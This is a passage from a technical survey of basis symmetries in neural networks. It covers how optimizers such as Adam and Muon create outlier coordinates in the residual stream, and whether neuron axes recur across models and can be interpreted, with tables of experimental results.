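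The signs matter when researchers match the coordinates of one model to those of another. The usual method records both models' activations on the same text and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. If a coordinate has changed sign, its correlation with its true partner is −1, so the method avoids the correct match. Sweeney proves that, for uncorrelated coordinates, the method recovers only those with a positive sign, even with unlimited data. If just one sign is negative, the method recovers that coordinate too, because no other partner is left. On models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a known random signed permutation, the method recovered 49.4 to 49.9 percent of the coordinates. Maximizing the absolute correlations instead recovered all of them.

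Sweeney also took the weight changes that had taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews and transferred them to a relabelled copy of the model. Accuracy was 94.4 percent with the correct signed permutation, compared with 94.5 percent originally. It dropped to 52.3 percent when the permutation was correct but the signs were left out, about the same as without the weight changes. The signs are necessary for transferring steering vectors for the same reason.

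These are all exact rewritings of one model. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B come from different training runs, and the best signed permutation between them predicted new activations worse than a constant would have (R² = −0.72). An orthogonal map reached 0.15 and a general linear map 0.47. Fitting can also easily produce false sign flips. When Sweeney shuffled the text so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded, half of the fitted signs were still negative. Signs did help in a much smaller pair of networks trained on the same text from different random weights. Fitted permutations reduced the rise in loss during interpolation from 1.68 to 0.66, and signed permutations reduced it to 0.42.

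### Breaking the symmetry of attention on purpose

*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) proposes removing the rotational freedom of attention heads during training. The motivation is Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimizer that treats training as frictionless motion. If rotating a head's coordinates doesn't change the loss, this motion conserves angular momentum, much as a ball can circle inside a frictionless bowl without reaching the bottom. The energy in the circling motion can't be used to reduce the loss.

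They add one random vector to all the queries in a head and another to all the values, and draw new vectors for each batch of training data. The model does not learn these biases, because learned biases could rotate with the queries and values, and the basis would again be free to rotate. A single fixed vector would not be enough, because rotations around it would still leave the scores unchanged.

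They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. The table gives the best validation loss from two runs with each optimizer.

| Optimizer | Standard attention | With random biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The first three optimizers at least roughly respect the rotational symmetry, and all three improved. AdamW, whose updates already depend on the choice of axes, got worse. This pattern fits the theory, but the large gain for ECD came from models with PReLU, a version of ReLU with a learned slope for negative values. With GELU, the more usual choice for GPT-2, the standard ECD models reached a loss of 3.17, and the biases lowered it by only 0.03. Scores on logic puzzles rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points across twelve ECD models, with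 a standard deviation of 8.8, a gain that Silverstein and colleagues say is not statistically significant.

The biases also gave the heads a direction that seems to have an interpretable role. At inference the model uses the average query bias b, which adds b·k to the score of every key k, increasing attention to tokens whose keys align with b. In one head, the most aligned tokens included "Given", "Considering" and "Nonetheless", and the least aligned were word fragments such as "oll". All twelve ECD models favoured words that start sentences.

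But most of the freedom returns once training ends, because the finished network has only one fixed query bias. Any Λ with Λb = b leaves every score unchanged, since b·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = (Λ⁻¹b)·k = b·k. For d_h = 64, this condition removes 64 of the 4,096 free numbers in Λ. The average value bias was zero in the runs in the table, so the finished networks kept all the freedom in their values. Silverstein and colleagues ranked tokens by the cosine between k and b. Such a Λ can change this cosine because it can change the length of k. Ranking tokens by b·k would give the same order in all equivalent networks.

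## How optimizers pick out a basis that the loss does not

If a transformer uses RMSNorm, we can rotate its residual stream and adjust the weights without changing any output. The training loss doesn't change either, so it doesn't favor the stored axes over any others. Yet in large trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream are often far larger than the rest, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, is a large part of the reason.

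### Gradient descent, Adam and rotations

Let w be the list of all the weights and L(w) the loss. Gradient descent repeats the step

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose an orthogonal map R of the weights never changes the loss, so L(Rw) = L(w). Rotating the residual stream by Q is such a map. It replaces each matrix V that writes to the stream with QV, and each matrix W that reads from it with WQᵀ.

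Differentiating L(Rw) = L(w) gives Rᵀ∇L(Rw) = ∇L(w), so ∇L(Rw) = R∇L(w). A step from Rw therefore leads to

Rw − ηR∇L(w) = R(w − η∇L(w)),

which is R applied to the result of a step from w. If two runs start at w and Rw and see the same data in the same order, R relates them at every later step as well, and they always compute the same function. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give essentially this proof. It also works with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients, because the sum rotates along with its terms.

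Training usually starts from random weights. If these are Gaussian with equal variance, the rotated weights Rw are as likely a starting point as w, so each finished network is as likely as any rotated copy of it. Gradient descent therefore cannot favour the stored axes. Weight decay does not change this, because rotations preserve the sum of the squared weights.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, and repeats the step

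w ← w − η m/(√v + ε),

where the square root and the division act on each entry separately and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting the averages at zero, m is the gradient g and v is its square. Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by about η, however large or small the gradient is.

Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and this operation does not commute with rotation. For example, the gradient g = (3,1) has squares (9,1). Rotating g by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), whose squares are (2,8), whereas rotating (9,1) gives (5.66, 7.07). Adam's first step is opposite to (1,1) in both coordinate systems, because both entries of the gradient are positive in each. An equivariant optimizer would have rotated its step with the gradient, to the direction opposite to (0,1). The first steps of the two runs are therefore 45 degrees apart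 once we undo the rotation.

Adam is, however, equivariant under signed permutations. If P reorders the entries of g and flips some signs, m becomes Pm. The squares of Pg are the squares of g in a new order, so v is only reordered, and m/√v becomes P(m/√v) at every step.

Signed permutations are the only orthogonal maps that commute with Adam's first step. That step depends only on the signs in the gradient, so a commuting map Q must send every list of 1s and −1s to another such list. Two lists that differ only in entry i differ by 2eᵢ or −2eᵢ, so their images differ by 2Qeᵢ or −2Qeᵢ, whose entries can only be 0, 2 or −2. Since Q preserves length, each column Qeᵢ has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1.

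Adam can thus make the stored axes, as a group, different from other directions, but it does not favour one axis over another. If the starting weights and the architecture treat all coordinates alike, which ones become unusual is random.

Maes and colleagues measured how much Adam benefits from the stored axes by rotating the gradients, letting Adam compute its step, and rotating the step back. Random rotations of all the weights slowed training by 16 percent for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96 percent for a small vision transformer, but made little difference to a ResNet-50. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did not slow training. Rotations computed from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient sped up GPT-2's training, so the stored axes are better for Adam than random ones but not the best available.

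The axes can also affect which function Adam learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained small ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, one worse than gradient descent's.

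### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these extreme values line up with single coordinates. Their 200-million-parameter language model had a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text.

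To avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold, they used *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a single activation with coordinates h₁, …, h_d, mean μ and variance σ², it is the average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ over the coordinates, divided by σ⁴. They then averaged this over many tokens. (Independent component analysis also uses fourth powers, but it averages over inputs for one coordinate at a time.)

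They argue that the kurtosis should be 3 if no basis is privileged, because each feature then points in a random direction. One can draw a random direction by sampling every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result to length 1. An activation is a sum of such directions with various strengths, and sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so its coordinates should look like samples from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3.

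A single large coordinate raises the kurtosis sharply. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and the remaining one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates, contributing a term of typical size 0.56 to each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, the kurtosis was likewise far above 3 in the stored coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

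The test works in only one direction. They point out that a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the basis is arbitrary. The kurtosis would also be about 3 if each coordinate represented its own concept and the concepts had independent Gaussian strengths of equal variance.

They then tested whether LayerNorm was the cause, since its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate both depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and so treats every rotated basis alike. The model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

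Numerical precision was another possible explanation. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model's residual stream and weights, the loss changed by much less than it does between random seeds. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to rotate by building rotations into a trained language model's weights, which removes outliers before the model's numbers are rounded to 4 bits.

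To test the effect of numerical precision during training as well, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each read or write. Both trained as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with a shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared once the activations were rotated back into the coordinates that the layers use. With independent rotations, the tails in those coordinates were only slightly heavy.

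The shared rotation provides little evidence about Adam because it cancels between writing and reading. Apart from rounding errors, the loss is the same function of the weights as before, so any optimizer would produce the same weights. The result therefore counts against explanations based on rounding in the residual stream, but not against other causes. The independent rotations are more informative because they leave each layer's stored axes unrelated to those of the other layers, and the outliers nearly vanish. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers build up outliers together when they share a basis, and they provisionally attributed this to Adam, the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes.

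Training the same network with both optimizers tests this directly. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent with momentum. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a fuller comparison using GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, including some trained with *OrthoAdam*, which rotates the gradients by fixed random matrices, applies Adam and rotates the step back. The comparison also varied the normalization and the attention softmax. Standard softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, and the modified version removes this constraint so that a head can attend to nothing.

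| Optimizer | Softmax | Normalization | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | Modified | RMSNorm, single gain | 140 |
| RMSProp (like Adam, without momentum) | Modified | RMSNorm, single gain | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Modified | RMSNorm, single gain | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent | Modified | RMSNorm, single gain | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | RMSNorm, single gain | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | RMSNorm, separate gains | 381 |
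| OrthoAdam | Modified | LayerNorm | 188 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard | RMSNorm, single gain | 323 |

The first five rows support the view that Adam causes the high kurtosis. Poor training alone doesn't explain the low kurtosis under gradient descent, because the model trained with momentum predicted text slightly better than the Adam model, though it took eight times as many steps. The OrthoAdam model predicted text as well as the Adam model after the same number of steps.

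The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause, since separate gains bring the outliers back even under OrthoAdam. A rotated copy of a network with separate gains usually cannot be written in the same format, so the loss is no longer symmetric under rotations of the stored weights, and the proof above does not cover even gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues still found outliers when they removed separate gains but trained with Adam, and Kaul and colleagues still found them when they changed Adam but kept separate gains. Both results make sense if either cause can produce outliers by itself.

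The result with standard softmax is harder to explain. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the attention scores, so softmax alone cannot make some axes different from others, and something else in that model must have done so.

### Which update rules respect rotations

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general criterion. Suppose the loss depends on two matrices U and V only through the product UVᵀ, as it does with the query and key weights of an attention head. Replacing U with UQ and V with VQ, for any orthogonal Q, leaves the product unchanged, and each gradient G becomes GQ. An update rule Φ that uses only the current gradient is equivariant if

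Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every G and every orthogonal Q.

An update rule Φ satisfies Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every orthogonal Q exactly when Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G for some matrix H that depends only on GGᵀ. If Φ has this form, the condition holds because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, and let Q fix the rows of G and flip every direction perpendicular to them. Then GQ = G, so Φ(G) = Φ(G)Q, and the rows of Φ(G) have no perpendicular part. They are therefore combinations of the rows of G, so Φ(G) = CG for some matrix C. Any other gradient with the same GGᵀ equals GR for some orthogonal R, and its update is Φ(G)R = CGR, so the same C works for it and we can set H(GGᵀ) = C.

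Gradient descent meets the condition with H equal to η times the identity. A rule that applies the same function to every entry of the gradient meets it only if that function is linear, so Adam's first step, which is nonlinear, does not. Rules with memory, such as momentum, need a separate argument, because their step can be nonzero even when the current gradient is zero.

Singh tested nine optimizers on a problem with many perfect solutions. Each had to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine its 1,600 entries. Gradient descent from a small starting point tends to find low-rank solutions because it grows large components first. Singh measured the relative distance between the recovered and hidden matrices after each optimizer had fitted the measurements almost exactly.

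Four of the optimizers are equivariant: gradient descent, Shampoo, Muon, and scalar-Adam, which gives all the weights one scale instead of one each. The other five, Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor, apply a nonlinear operation entry by entry. With the best learning rate for each optimizer and three random seeds, every equivariant run had an error of at most 0.313 and every other run had an error of at least 0.337. Adam averaged 0.570 and scalar-Adam 0.201.

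The clean split is weaker evidence for the importance of equivariance than it seems. On larger matrices, signum and Shampoo did not follow the pattern, and another equivariant rule reached an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. Singh also tried a version of Adam that shares one scale within each row of a factor, which restores equivariance but still lets the scale differ between rows. Its error was 0.461, so the loss of equivariance accounts for only about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Equivariance determines whether an optimizer depends on the basis, but not how well it recovers the matrix.

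A test on attention heads isolates the basis more directly. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47, with the same data in the same order. In one kind of pair, the two models started with exactly the same function but different coordinates inside their heads, because Singh had randomly rotated one model's queries and keys. In a control pair, the models differed only by random changes of about 10⁻⁷ in the weights, which shows how far tiny numerical differences make two runs diverge.

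After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the control twins. By the end of training, the rotated twins' query-key products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56 percent of their size. With gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed as close together as the control twins. Muon's rotated twins drifted apart later in training, but so did its control twins, which suggests numerical instability rather than dependence on the basis.

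The product W_QᵀW_K determines the attention scores and is the same in all coordinates. The two networks trained with Adam ended up with different products, so they learned different attention functions, not just the same function in different coordinates. Changing coordinates doesn't affect what a finished network computes, but making the same change before training with Adam can alter what the network learns.

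Adam can also move weights in directions that do not affect the loss. Suppose the loss is (3w₁ + w₂ − 10)² and both weights start at 0. The gradient is always a multiple of (3,1), so gradient descent ends at (3,1). Adam gives both weights equal steps and, if it settles, ends at (2.5, 2.5), where the loss is also zero. The two solutions differ by a multiple of (1,−3), a direction along which the loss is flat, because Adam's steps have a component in that direction and the gradient does not.

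*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) measured the same effect in 16-layer networks with residual connections but no activation functions. Between 38 and 86 percent of the length of Adam's updates came from directions in which the loss was exactly flat. This drift disrupted the alignment between the main directions of neighbouring layers' weights. The average cosine between these main directions was 0.26 without an activation function and 0.96 with ReLU, which removes nearly all the flat directions.

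### Muon and what remains of the outliers

*Muon*, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, averages past gradients into a matrix M and takes a step proportional to UVᵀ. Here M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is the diagonal matrix of M's nonzero singular values. This sets each of these values to 1, though in practice Muon approximates the result without computing the decomposition. Rotating a layer's output or input coordinates by Q replaces M with QM or MQᵀ, and the step becomes QUVᵀ or UVᵀQᵀ. Muon is therefore equivariant under rotations of both the inputs and the outputs.

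Developers have trained several large models with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it. But developers usually train the embeddings and biases with Adam. In *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle describes a typical setup in which AdamW is also used for the output layer and the gains. The embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so Adam still acts on the stream's stored axes even in a model trained mostly with Muon.

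Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Some had a single gain in each normalization layer, and some had an *embedding projection*, a learned matrix between the embeddings and the rest of the network. With this matrix, the axes on which Adam trains the embeddings no longer coincide with those of the residual stream.

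| Optimizer | Single gain | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon, including embeddings | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Switching the hidden layers to Muon barely reduced the outliers while Adam still trained the embeddings. The outliers disappeared only when Park and colleagues addressed all three sources of dependence on the axes. The final model, trained on a trillion tokens, also had none. These results agree well with those of Kaul and colleagues, who removed the dependence with a different method.

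The comparison does not show how much Muon itself contributed, because it includes no Adam model with both architectural changes. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same point about separating the optimizer's effect from the architecture's.

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos et al., 2025) compared six optimizers on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, measuring outliers by the ratio of the largest to the median activation. The ratio was lowest with Muon, as expected, but highest with Shampoo, which is also equivariant in theory. Higher learning rates raised it for every optimizer. The models used RMSNorm, whose separate gain for each coordinate would leave one source of preferred axes, but this would not explain why Shampoo had a higher ratio than AdamW. Equivariance alone is therefore a poor predictor of outlier size.

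The size of the outliers was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell when engineers rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, the practical problem that motivates much of this work. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, which had equal loss before rounding, average accuracy afterwards was 63.9 percent with Shampoo, 62.5 percent with AdamW and 47.8 percent with Muon. Vlassis and colleagues explain that outlier measures describe one layer at a time and don't capture how rounding errors build up across layers.

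Two other results on Muon provide less evidence about the residual stream than they appear to. *S2D* (2026) reports large outliers under both AdamW and Muon in SigLIP-2, an image-and-text model, but it measured these inside an MLP block, where an elementwise activation function already picks out the neuron basis. In *Advancing Model Refinement*, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) first reported that models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy under rounding than those fine-tuned with AdamW. They withdrew the finding after discovering that their software had used AdamW in both arms of the comparison.

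### From preferred axes to concepts

Adam's dependence on the stored axes does not imply that the network's concepts lie along them, because an optimizer that depends on the axes can also spread a quantity across coordinates. In the example with the loss (3w₁ + w₂ − 10)², gradient descent put three times as much weight on the first coordinate as on the second, whereas Adam divided the weight equally. Only Adam depends on the axes, yet its solution points exactly midway between them, while gradient descent's points closer to the first.

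Outliers are better evidence because they lie along axes, but kurtosis measures how large the coordinates are, not what they represent. Suppose the first of 1,280 coordinates is 20 for every input, while the concepts lie along random directions in the other 1,279. The kurtosis is about 74 for a typical input, but the outlier coordinate contains no information about the input, and no concept has its own axis.

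Real outliers may be similar. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the text, and they suggest that these coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer and correspond to no meaningful feature. This is a hypothesis, and a constant coordinate could still be useful to the network, for example as a bias for the next layer or as a way to control how much normalization shrinks the other coordinates. Finding out would require changing the coordinate and seeing what happens to the outputs.

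The evidence also concerns few coordinates. The 20 to 60 outliers that Elhage and colleagues counted are at most 5 percent of the residual stream. A single coordinate can produce a high average kurtosis, so we can't infer anything about the other 95 percent from it.

Good performance does not require outliers. Before rounding, the model from which Park and colleagues had removed them averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. It also still had *attention sinks*, heads that direct most of their attention to the first tokens of a text. Some researchers had thought these heads caused the outliers. But we cannot infer from these results where the concepts lie in a network that does have outliers. Rotating a finished network does not settle this either, because training with Adam could still have put some concepts on the stored axes.

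Rotating a network can make an outlier undetectable by kurtosis, but the large component is still there and still raises the cosines between activations. If two inputs share a coordinate of 20 and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between their activations is about 400/1,679, or 0.24, both before and after rotation. Subtracting the average activation removes this effect. Researchers who find unexpectedly high cosines in a residual stream should therefore check for large constant components, whether or not they lie along an axis.

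A direction can also be special because of its role in the network. Guda distinguishes the fixed coordinates that an optimizer leaves behind from structure tied to what the model does, and studies the residual stream relative to the predicted token's readout vector. Rotating the network also rotates this vector, so the claim that a direction matters for the prediction does not depend on the stored axes.

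This vector lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most, which Guda finds striking. But these angles correspond to cosines of about 0.05 to 0.10, and random directions in so many dimensions typically have smaller ones. So the near-right angle alone does not show that the model's predictions are kept away from its main directions of variation.

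## Tests of whether neuron axes recur and can be interpreted

Outlier coordinates are evidence that the residual stream has a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture or training treats differently from other directions. This evidence doesn't show that a second training run would produce similar neurons, or that a person could say what any neuron represents.

A network's axes *recur* if separately trained networks have neurons that respond to inputs in the same way, and a neuron is *interpretable* if its activation tracks a property that people can name. Axes can recur more than chance predicts only if the basis is privileged, because a training process that treats all rotations alike is equally likely to produce any rotated copy of a network. A privileged basis does not guarantee recurrence, because ReLU privileges the neuron axes even in a network with random weights, whose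 neurons need not resemble those of any other network. Recurring neurons may also be hard to interpret, like the neuron in the sheared example that always encodes x₁ + x₂.

### The rotation test

Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. The rotation test replaces X with XQ, where Q is a random rotation. This changes only the axes, preserving all distances and angles between activations and everything an unpenalized linear probe can extract from them. The researcher then computes an axis-dependent score for X and for many rotated copies. If the neuron axes are no different from any others, X should score about the same as the copies.

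For example, suppose two networks each have one neuron for a factor s₁ and one for an independent factor s₂ of equal variance. The score, which is the average absolute correlation between each neuron in the second network and its best match in the first, is 1. If we rotate the first network by 45 degrees, its neurons become (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and the score drops to 0.71. With 768 independent factors of equal variance, a random rotation would reduce it to about 0.12.

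The size of the drop does not directly measure how closely the axes match. If the activations all lay along a single line, every neuron would be a multiple of the same quantity, and the score would be 1 before and after any rotation. Conversely, the score can fall even when the two networks' axes have nothing in common. If one neuron varies far more than the rest, a rotation spreads that variation over all the new axes, which then resemble each other and leave the target neurons fewer distinct candidates to match.

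Early results with image classifiers conflicted. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found random directions as interpretable as single neurons, but Bau and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), found that rotating a layer reduced the number of interpretable units. The effect is visible by eye in the first layer of a classifier. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, displayed the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many are clear edge detectors, but after a random rotation hardly any trace of edge detection remains.

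### Matching neurons between networks of different sizes

Testing for recurrence requires a way to pair neurons. If two networks have equally many, we can search for the permutation that brings their neurons closest together. Khosla and Williams generalized this to networks of different sizes by allowing a neuron to divide its weight among several partners. Let xᵢ be the list of neuron i's activations on all the inputs in one network, and yⱼ the same for neuron j in the other. The *soft matching distance* is

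d(X, Y) = √(min Σ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

where the minimum is over all tables P of nonnegative weights in which each of the N_x rows sums to 1/N_x and each of the N_y columns sums to 1/N_y. When N_x = N_y, some permutation always achieves the minimum, so the distance reduces to one-to-one matching, apart from a constant factor.

We can also score a matching by correlation. If we centre every neuron's activations and scale them to length 1, then ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = 2 − 2rᵢⱼ, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two neurons. The weights in P add up to 1, so d² = 2 − 2s, where s = Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ is the weighted average correlation. The matching that minimizes the distance therefore also maximizes s.

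A simpler score pairs each neuron with its best match and lets several neurons share a partner. Khosla and Williams show that this can make a large network look similar to networks that have nothing in common with each other. Suppose X and Y have three neurons each, with no correlation between the two networks, and Z has six neurons that copy all of them. The simpler score is 1 for both X–Z and Y–Z, but 0 for X–Y. Soft matching gives 0.5 for X–Z and Y–Z because it must also match the half of Z's neurons that have no counterpart in the smaller network.

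Khosla and Williams applied the rotation test to convolutional image classifiers, using s as the score. They compared networks that differed in random seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They rotated gradually using fractional powers Q^α, from no rotation at α = 0 to the full random rotation at α = 1. In every comparison, the match was best in the original coordinates and declined as α increased, in both early and late layers. ReLU already gives these layers a privileged basis, and the decline shows that responses along those axes are also partly similar across networks.

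### Two baselines for convergence

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) came to a more sceptical conclusion in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They also trained pairs of ResNet20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, matched their neurons one to one and averaged the correlations. If large networks converged on the same neurons, the average correlation should approach 1 as the layers get wider, but it stayed almost constant up to 32 times the standard width. Except in the narrowest networks, trained pairs also matched less well than untrained pairs with random weights.

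Brown and colleagues' results also suggest that a small drop in accuracy when interpolating between two networks' weights is weak evidence that their neurons match. The accuracy of wide networks barely drops after permuting one network's neurons to match the other's. But the drop also shrinks with width without any permutation, and even when averaging a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, which could explain the small drop in each case.

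The two papers studied similar networks but used different baselines, so their results are compatible. Khosla and Williams compared a trained pair of networks with a rotated copy of the same pair. Brown and colleagues compared a trained pair with an untrained pair, and with a perfect match. Suppose an untrained pair scores 0.6 before and after rotation, while a trained pair scores 0.4 before and 0.3 after. Training has then made the networks less similar neuron by neuron, but it has also made their neuron axes match better than random axes. An untrained pair could score highly just because its activations vary in few directions.

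In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) followed pairs of Pythia language models with different seeds through 29 checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In all but the smallest size, the matching score peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The average advantage over random rotations still grew, from 0.003 before training (not statistically distinguishable from zero) to 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 steps.

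Brown and colleagues also tested whether the basis matters within one network. They took a convolutional network with 92 percent accuracy, rotated a layer's values just before the activation function, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. Retraining could not undo the rotation. When they repeated this on successive layers, the network performed about as badly as if those layers had kept random weights. The neuron axes are therefore privileged in such a network, even though another network may use them differently.

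Neuron axes recur much more when two networks share their early layers. When Brown and colleagues trained a second network on top of the frozen first two blocks of another, the later neurons of the two networks matched far better, in a convolutional network and a vision transformer alike. Part of this improvement may be copying, because both architectures have residual connections that carry the frozen blocks' output forward to later layers.

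### Twelve language models

In their main experiment, de Varda and colleagues tested the residual stream, where no activation function acts on single coordinates. They used 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, two of LLaMA-3.2, three of Mamba (which is not a transformer), and one each of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. To compute the score, they matched each target to the neuron that correlated with it most strongly on training inputs, ignoring sign, then measured the pair's correlation on new inputs. Letting targets share a neuron favours wide networks, as explained above, but this doesn't bias the rotation test because rotation doesn't change a network's width.

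To test recurrence, de Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with the other 11 language models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The targets were those models' neuron activations on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the neuron axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference of 0.021 is small, but it was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models matched each other best, at 0.30, but the neuron axes' advantage over random rotations was about the same for this pair as for the others.

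De Varda and colleagues also used brain scans as targets, taken while people read the same sentences in two separate experiments. To test interpretability, they used linguistic properties as targets: whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical (in 12 kinds of construction), whether a noun fits a category, and people's ratings of 13,372 words for six senses and three aspects of emotion. The table gives the advantage of the neuron axes over random rotations and the score of the best rotation they found by gradient descent. The brain figures are for all the language-responsive voxels (small volumes of brain tissue).

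| Target | Advantage over random rotations | Models with an advantage | Score of best rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.007 | 12 of 12 | 0.057 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.010 | 12 of 12 | 0.067 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
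| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

On every target, the best rotation scored higher than the neuron axes in all 12 models. For the brain scans, the neuron axes scored 0.044 and 0.047, about a third of the way from random rotations to the best one. The gap was larger for the linguistic properties and for other language models. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". They contrast these axes with those of vision networks, which Khosla and co-workers had found to be much closer to the best rotation.

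The meaning of the shortfall depends on the target. A rotation can turn any direction into an axis, so for a single property the best rotation makes one axis point along the best linear probe. The last five rows therefore compare single neurons with linear probes, and the probes predictably do better. De Varda and colleagues also found one rotation that did about equally well on all the linguistic properties at once. This requires only 23 axes, which easily fit in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so the result does not show that some rotation would make every neuron interpretable. The comparison with other language models is a stricter test because one rotation has to match hundreds of neurons simultaneously.

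The advantage is convincing evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, since it appears across such different targets. Averaged over the models, it was positive for every target at each of four depths, and statistically significant in 28 of these 32 cases. Differences in scale could still account for some of it. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each text because its huge activations had inflated the results. They also standardized each column, which removes the differences in scale if done before the rotation.

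A neuron can pass this test without having a clear meaning, because it only has to track a property better than a random direction does, and it may also respond to many other things. The brain result is even less direct evidence about single cells, since each voxel contains a very large number of them.

Linear probes also concentrated their weight on fewer coordinates in the neuron basis than in a random basis. De Varda and colleagues fitted ridge probes for the linguistic properties and computed the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few coordinates have most of the weight. In every model, kurtosis was higher in the original coordinates than after random rotations. But a probe may put a large weight on a neuron only to cancel noise, as in the examples from Haufe and colleagues, so a heavily weighted neuron need not encode the property.

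The advantage grows during training, which suggests that the models mostly learn it. De Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam optimizer as one possible cause, and also that a residual-stream coordinate may inherit its responses from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it. They tested neither idea, and the separate gains in normalization layers could also be a cause.

### Activation functions without preferred axes

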